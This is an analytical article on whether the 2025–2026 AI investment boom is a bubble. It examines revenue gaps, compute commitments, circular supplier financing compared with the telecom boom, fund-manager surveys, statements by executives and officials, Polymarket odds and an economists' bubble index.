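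At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, which brings the two companies' combined revenue to about $118 billion. That is less than a fifth of the $630 billion a year Cahn's figures imply. The comparison is too harsh because it leaves out Microsoft's and Google's AI products and Meta's use of AI to sell more advertising. Many of the chips companies bought in 2026 have also barely begun operating.

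The gap between required and actual revenue has grown in dollars but shrunk relative to revenue. In September 2023, Cahn's figure of $200 billion was 200 times OpenAI's revenue. The July 2026 figure of $1.5 trillion was about 13 times what the two leading developers were earning by the autumn. The remaining gap could close in a few years if revenue grew at Anthropic's recent pace, but it wouldn't close at all at OpenAI's pace since September.

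### Commitments and debt

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That first-year amount is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The rest averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. If computing stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover that, three times the current rate. The danger is in the later years, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit even before the IPO.

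Headline commitments can understate or overstate what a company will have to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside the $895.4 billion total. But Anthropic can end some contracts early. Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes a deal to rent computing from SpaceX for up to $45 billion through May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is bound to pay less than $4 billion.

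Hyperscalers have also made large financial commitments, many of which do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the AI industry, cites a November 2026 Federal Reserve report that puts such commitments at over $3 trillion. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) divides them into about $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and $2 trillion of other commitments. These include "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a company pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and guarantees to cover the loss if a data center is worth less than expected when a lease ends.

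Zitron adds the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a total of more than $4.6 trillion. That total counts some computing twice, once when OpenAI promises to rent it from Microsoft and again when Microsoft promises to lease the building. The overlap is also a risk, because Microsoft would still owe its landlord if OpenAI stopped paying. According to Zitron, OpenAI accounts for over $718 billion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have under contract.

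### Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI

Circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products, makes these figures harder to read. The most famous example is a letter of intent from September 2025, in which Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

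Nvidia's chief executive had put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. For each gigawatt, the money would have moved roughly like this:

1. Nvidia pays $10 billion for OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI and its partners raise at least another $40 billion from lenders, investors and customers.
3. They pay Nvidia $35 billion for chips and spend the rest on buildings, power and other equipment.
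4. Nvidia records $35 billion of revenue. The $10 billion appears in its accounts as an investment, so it doesn't reduce profit.

So about 29 cents of each dollar of chip sales would have been money Nvidia had invested in OpenAI. If the chips cost $9 billion to make, Nvidia would end up with $16 billion more cash, plus the shares. It would keep that cash even if OpenAI failed and the shares became worthless. Whoever had supplied the other $40 billion would bear most of the loss, with used chips and a building as security.

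Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI never became a binding contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank. The $70 billion difference is a good reason to discount such announcements until the companies sign a contract.

Other suppliers have made different bargains:

| Deal | What the supplier offered | What the customer agreed to buy |
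|---|---|---|
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Rights to up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Six gigawatts of AMD chips |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $15 billion of investment | $30 billion of Microsoft computing |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $25 billion of investment | Over $100 billion of Amazon computing over ten years |

AMD's offer works like a discount. OpenAI earns AMD shares in stages as it installs chips and AMD's share price rises. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a smaller share of the company. In the second deal, Microsoft supplied only $5 billion of the $15 billion but receives the whole $30 billion order. Microsoft will spend some of that money on Nvidia chips.

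Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to a loan. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and whose interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed all $42 billion at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

### Ordinary supplier finance or a repeat of telecom?

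Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Aircraft and car makers lend to buyers, and a chipmaker with spare cash can reasonably invest some of it in a customer that is growing fast but short of money. The supplier secures an order, and the customer gets equipment before a rival does. The supplier may also know better than a bank whether the customer's business will work.

Circular deals went wrong in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to young network companies, which used the money to buy from Lucent. One of them, Winstar, had a $2 billion credit line from Lucent and went bankrupt in 2001. American courts later found that Lucent, to meet its own sales targets, had pushed Winstar to buy equipment before it was needed, and sometimes equipment it never needed. The loans had made demand look stronger than it was, and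 when the borrowers failed, Lucent lost the money and the customers.

Grogan (2026) makes a similar charge against AI in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that a hyperscaler invests in a developer at a price it sets itself, gets the money back as cloud revenue, and has no reason to want the developer to economize. The incentive is real, but the claim about prices fits Anthropic poorly. Anthropic (2026) named investment firms such as Capital Group and GIC as leaders of its May funding round, which included $15 billion from hyperscalers. Investors with no computing to sell therefore helped set the price, and the public paid a higher price in November.

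The best test of which reading is right is whether the customer could pay for the equipment out of its own sales. Anthropic could in the third quarter, when its revenue was well above its computing costs. OpenAI looks much weaker. Zitron estimates that OpenAI accounted for about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue that quarter, while a $50 billion run rate implies that its own revenue was at most about $12.5 billion. It also has to pay staff and other suppliers, so it depends on investors to keep buying.

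It also matters whether anyone uses the equipment. Telecom companies laid far more fiber than their traffic could fill, whereas AI developers in late 2026 were paying extra for computing at short notice. Warning signs would include idle chips, falling chip rental prices, customers who buy only when the supplier lends them money, and suppliers whose customers' unpaid bills grow faster than sales.

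Even healthy overall demand would not protect every lender. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-center contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5%, while Anthropic rose 4.1%. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* quotes an analyst who saw a shift in demand rather than a collapse. If that is right, the industry as a whole may still earn enough to pay for its data centers, but revenue from customers who move to Anthropic would not help OpenAI pay Oracle.

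## What investors, executives and forecasters say, and the odds they give

Whether AI spending pays off depends on future sales. Many investors, executives and economists have predicted the outcome, and some have given odds. In autumn 2026 those odds ranged widely, from 6% to 97%, mostly because people were answering different questions.

### Bank of America's fund-manager survey

Every month, Bank of America surveys professional investors worldwide on how they have invested their clients' money and what worries them. The November 2026 survey ran from November 6 to 12, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). It had 193 respondents managing $526 billion, of whom 169, managing $461 billion, answered the global questions that newspapers usually quote.

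Three of the survey's questions are worded similarly but cover different things. One is whether "AI stocks are in a bubble", which is about current prices. In October 2025, 54% of the managers agreed that they were and 38% disagreed, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A month earlier, 41% had agreed.

In November 2025, 45% of managers surveyed picked an AI bubble from a list as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. The 45% is the share of managers who chose that answer, not the probability of a bubble or a crash. A manager who thinks AI shares are fairly priced could still pick it, and so could one who sees only a 5% chance of a crash.

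The answer "companies are overinvesting" is about companies' spending, not their share prices. Bank of America reports it as a net figure, the share of managers who say companies invest too much minus the share who say too little. EconoTimes wrote that 38% of managers held this view in November 2026, but a Bloomberg report carried in Arabic by Al Bayan gives 38% as a record net figure. The share who thought companies were overinvesting was therefore probably higher, for example 50%, with 12% saying they invested too little. A year earlier the net figure was 20%.

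The table shows how other answers changed in a month. Its data come from Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) and *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). "Net overweight" is the share of managers who hold more of something than their benchmark does, minus the share who hold less.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest tail risk is an AI bubble | 23% | 34% |
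| Biggest tail risk is a disorderly rise in bond yields | 31–33% | 13% |
| Expect a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Net overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight in shares of all kinds | 44% | 41% |
| Cash, as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The AI bubble rose to the top of the tail-risk list partly because some managers stopped worrying about bond yields. Each manager names only one risk, so they had to choose another.

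The 34% is even harder to compare with the 45% of November 2025, because in November 2026 another 31% of managers picked a credit event, such as a default, at an AI hyperscaler. Together, 65% named a danger that comes from AI. Some of the 31% would probably have picked the bubble if the list had offered no other AI risk, so the drop from 45% to 34% doesn't necessarily mean that managers had become calmer.

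### What the survey can show

The survey opened the day after the S&P 500's 4.4% fall, and by the time Bank of America published it, chip shares had lost 27% since early October. People who have just lost money on AI shares are more likely to call them risky. Some of these managers had presumably sold technology shares during the fall, so the drop in their holdings may have helped cause the fall as well as being a reaction to it. The survey is therefore weak evidence about where prices will go next.

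The survey is better evidence of what large investors own. Even after the steepest monthly cut in technology holdings since June 2006, more managers were overweight in the sector than underweight. They still named chip shares as the most crowded trade, and they held very little cash to buy with if prices fell further. A manager whose clients compare returns with an index every quarter has good reason to hold shares that seem too expensive, because a manager who leaves a bubble two years early could be fired.

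Bank of America's strategists use the survey as a contrarian signal. Michael Hartnett's team wrote that the AI euphoria was over but that investors weren't yet frightened enough to make shares a good buy. The team added that the best times to buy technology had come after managers went underweight. If gloomy answers are a reason to buy, they are weak evidence that a crash is coming.

Only 3% of managers predicted a recession. This is compatible with the 34%, since a tail risk is by definition unlikely. It also suggests that most of the 52% who expected a spending cut expected a modest one. Another cut like Microsoft's in October, which resulted from late deliveries, might count as a spending cut under the survey question but would be weak evidence about demand.

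The sample is also small. If Bank of America had picked its 169 respondents at random, the 34% would have a margin of error of about seven points. The jump from 30% to 52% is too large to be noise, but that is less clear for the rise from 23% to 34%.

### What executives say

Executives see orders and costs that outsiders can't, but most of them also gain or lose by what investors believe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the most famous warning at a dinner with reporters in August 2025. He agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and said that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money. He also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, which many headlines left out. The warning could have hurt OpenAI, which was then arranging a sale of employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation. But his examples were tiny start-ups with enormous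 valuations, which compete with OpenAI for money and staff, and he told the reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

According to *Is AI a bubble?* (Henrikh, 2026), a widely copied post on X, Altman told *Fortune* in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because questions about safety were still open. If OpenAI's revenue was about to stall, it may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

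Days later, Altman and Elon Musk backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of the most advanced models, and an index of chip shares fell 5.9% in one session. Henrikh compares this to investors' reaction when a company cuts its forecast. The comparison fits the price move, but it doesn't show that the executives had lost faith in demand, because slower development could mean fewer chip orders whatever their motive.

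Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the boom an industrial bubble at a conference in Turin in October 2025. He compared it with biotechnology in the 1990s, when many investors lost money but society kept the medicines, and said that banking bubbles are much worse. That distinction was clearer in 2025, when less of the construction depended on debt. Bezos owns a large stake in Amazon, and a month later the press reported that he was helping to run an AI start-up with $6.2 billion of funding. He therefore has an interest in the view that the losses will be temporary and the benefits permanent.

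Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that the boom had elements of irrationality and that no company, including his own, would be immune if it collapsed. Alphabet can pay for much of its building from advertising profits, so it could survive a crash that ruined weaker rivals, and Pichai risked little by being frank. Despite his warning, Alphabet later forecast that its 2026 spending would be more than double the roughly $91 billion it spent in 2025.

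Jensen Huang of Nvidia has the most obvious interest in denying a bubble and has done so most consistently. On a call with analysts in November 2025, he said that Nvidia saw something very different from a bubble. By June 2026 he was saying that only "lunatics" would question the returns on AI. In July he argued that this time is different because the boom is "not demand driven" or seasonal, by which he seems to have meant that computing is changing permanently, so chip sales won't follow their usual cycle of shortage and glut. He may be right, but Nvidia's sales can't show whether its customers will earn back what they spend.

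### Officials

Central bankers don't profit from AI shares, but they could start a panic by sounding too alarmed, and critics will blame them for any crash they failed to mention. These incentives favor warnings without odds or dates. In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the "risk of a sharp market correction has increased", and hours later Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), raised a similar alarm, according to the news agency AP. Another year of gains since then doesn't refute either warning, because neither included a deadline.

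In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The estimate does not measure how likely such a correction is.

At a press conference in October 2025, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the AI boom differed from the dot-com years because the leading companies actually have earnings. At the Federal Reserve's October 2026 meeting, nearly all the officials expressed concern about the growth of AI debt and the complicated ways companies were raising it. Jeff Schmid, who heads the Federal Reserve's Kansas City branch, had already said it was important to ask whether AI companies were becoming too big to fail. These views don't contradict Powell's, because companies can have large earnings and still borrow too much, and the borrowing grew a great deal between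 the two dates.

### Banks and investors

Analysts looking at much the same companies in late 2025 disagreed about them. Cingari's *Is the AI bubble about to burst, and what's driving analyst jitters?* contrasts the views of Andrew Garthwaite of UBS and Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs. Garthwaite saw the usual signs of a bubble, including small investors rushing to buy and people buying whenever prices fell. He also noted that expected earnings growth was close to zero outside the ten largest American companies. Oppenheimer replied that profits had risen along with AI share prices. Both could be right, since Garthwaite was mainly describing how investors behave and Oppenheimer what companies earn.

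In November 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 17% to 8,700 within twelve months. They gave a single number without odds, and the bank earns fees when companies sell shares and clients trade them. The asset manager GMO (2026) has the opposite interest, because it has long sold funds to people who worry about expensive markets. In January 2026 it expected the AI bubble to deflate and badly hurt the economy, but it did not yet see the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares.

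Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, put the euphoria at about 80% of the level reached in 1929 or 2000. His figure is an estimate of how far the boom has gone, though people sometimes misquote it as an 80% chance of a bubble. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, told the BBC in October 2025 that if the market was pricing in a 10% chance of a serious fall in shares, he would say about 30%, and that the fall could come within six months to two years.

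Dimon didn't say how large a fall would count as serious. The S&P 500 dropped more than 10% in the autumn of 2026, well within two years of his warning, but on December 4 it was still about 8% higher than when he spoke.

### The betting market

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events by trading contracts that pay $1 if the event happens. If a contract costs 10 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 10%. One set of contracts asks when the "AI bubble" will burst, and its rules define a burst very narrowly. According to copies of the rules in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* and *AI bubble burst by*, at least three events from a list must happen. The list includes:

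- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their record.
- SOXX, a fund that holds chip shares, closes 40% below its record.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, stays at or below $1 an hour for five days.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Supermicro closes 50% below its record.

Some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others. Shares in Supermicro, which builds servers, traded more than 50% below their 2024 record for most of 2025, whereas OpenAI has $130 billion of cash, so its bankruptcy would be extraordinary. The events must also occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". Henrikh takes this to mean that all three must happen within one 90-day window, but it could also mean within 90 days of the deadline, and traders have to guess which reading will apply.

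The market odds of a burst by the end of 2026 were 24% in mid-May, 22% in late July, 10% on September 23 and 6% on October 10. Orrery's *The market moved* gives the July figure and shows the odds rising 5.4 points in a day on about $2,500 of trading. Bettors had put about $3 million into the contracts by September, but a single trader could evidently still shift the odds on a quiet day.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) interpreted the October price as a 94% chance that the AI trade "holds through December". That was a mistake, because AI shares can do very badly without meeting the rule. Two recent crashes are not on the list. South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, lost 44% in 40 days over the summer. Chinese technology shares fell 40% between July and October, and several newspapers announced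 that China's AI bubble had burst.

The 6% also predates the November falls, so it is a poor guide to the odds in December. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) put Nvidia about 48% below its peak, two percentage points short of the first condition. The article appeared on November 27, but the figure probably dates from before Huang's return on November 23, since the rebound that followed would have reduced the loss to about a third.

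On September 23, traders also put the chance of a burst by June 30, 2027 at 21%. If both contracts use the same rule, the 21% includes the 10% chance of a burst before New Year. The implied chance of a burst in the first half of 2027, given none before, is

(21 − 10) / (100 − 10) ≈ 12%

The two prices imply a higher monthly risk of collapse before New Year than after it. A 10% chance over the 14 weeks to New Year is about 3.2% a month, while 12% over the following six months is about 2.2% a month. The later contract was more expensive only because it allowed more time, so the prices don't support Henrikh's conclusion that the crowd expects a collapse, but "not yet".

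It is hard to know how far to trust these traders. Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* that the traders had correctly predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets, then missed the October drop. A hit rate like that can come largely from easy predictions, such as whether a share will stay above a price far below its current one. A better test would be whether events that traders price at 10% happen about one time in ten, but nobody can run that test on a bubble market that has never paid out.

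### Economists' estimates

The highest probability comes from economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) presents their result as a 97% chance that AI is in a financial bubble. According to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026), the researchers had a large language model read about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* and pick out the roughly 468,000 that discuss financial markets. The model scored each one for signs of speculation, and the researchers used three statistical models to turn the scores into probabilities. The resulting index reached 97% for September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash.

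The estimate that the odds of an AI bubble are as high as 97% depends heavily on the choice of model. The Intellectualist (2026) reported in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* that two alternative methods gave a probability of about 40%.

Even the 97% only measures how closely today's journalism resembles journalism during past bubbles. The researchers compared their index with 22 known bubbles in ten countries, but historians tend to call a boom a bubble only if it ended badly, so the comparison may leave out booms that caused similar excitement and turned out to be justified. Also, unless the researchers prevented it, a language model could score a 1999 article as speculative partly because its training data included accounts of the crash of 2000.

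According to CFi.CN, the index gave a correct signal in 74% of bubble periods. The reliability of a signal also depends on how often the index gives false alarms. If, for example, one month in ten belongs to a bubble and the index gives a false alarm in 10% of the other months, then out of 1,000 months it would flag 74 bubble months and 90 ordinary ones, and a flag would be right only 45% of the time.

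The study is also a poor basis for telling people to expect a collapse. It found that journalists' warnings implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time, a pattern the researchers call "crying wolf". They respond that journalists are now much more worried than usual, and that unusual worry has been a better signal than the usual level. But journalists also follow share prices, and a year of records followed by a scare would give them plenty to report whether or not there is a bubble.

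Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, recently raised his estimate of the probability that American shares are in a bubble to 70%. In 2025 he argued against a bubble because companies were buying back their own shares instead of rushing to sell overpriced ones. Anthropic's record share sale has since weakened that argument. The 70% is one person's judgment, and no future event would settle whether it was right.

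### Why these odds cannot be averaged

| Forecaster and date | Event | Deadline | What would settle it | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket traders, October 10, 2026 | AI industry downturn | December 31, 2026 | Three events from the list | 6% |
| Polymarket traders, September 23, 2026 | AI industry downturn | June 30, 2027 | Three events from the list | 21% |
| Jamie Dimon, October 2025 | Serious fall in shares | Up to two years | No size given | About 30% |
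| Owen Lamont, November 2026 | US shares are in a bubble | None | No agreed test | 70% |
| London and Cambridge economists, for September 2026 | AI shares are in a bubble | None | No agreed test | 97%, or about 40% by other methods |

It is tempting to average the last column and call the result the consensus. But the chance that a bubble exists and the chance of a crash by some date are different quantities, linked by a formula:

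P(crash by date) = P(bubble) × P(crash by date, if bubble) + P(no bubble) × P(crash by date, if no bubble)

Suppose someone agrees with Lamont that there is a 70% chance of a bubble. They also think that a bubble has a 10% chance of crashing in the next six months, and that fairly priced shares have a 3% chance of crashing on bad news. By their estimates, the chance of a crash within six months is then 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 8%. The 70% and the 8% are consistent, but they are the probabilities of different things, so their average, 39%, is meaningless.

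Odds of a fall by a set date can't be averaged either unless they share a deadline and a threshold, because a later deadline can only raise the probability and a larger required fall can only lower it. The historical finding that about half of industries crashed within two years of doubling in price therefore doesn't conflict with Polymarket's 6%, which covered less than three months and required three separate events. Someone who predicted in October 2026 that the S&P 500 would fall 10% from its record by the end of the year was right by November 20, while someone who predicted that Nvidia would close 50% below its record was still wrong by two percentage points, on CFi.CN's figure.
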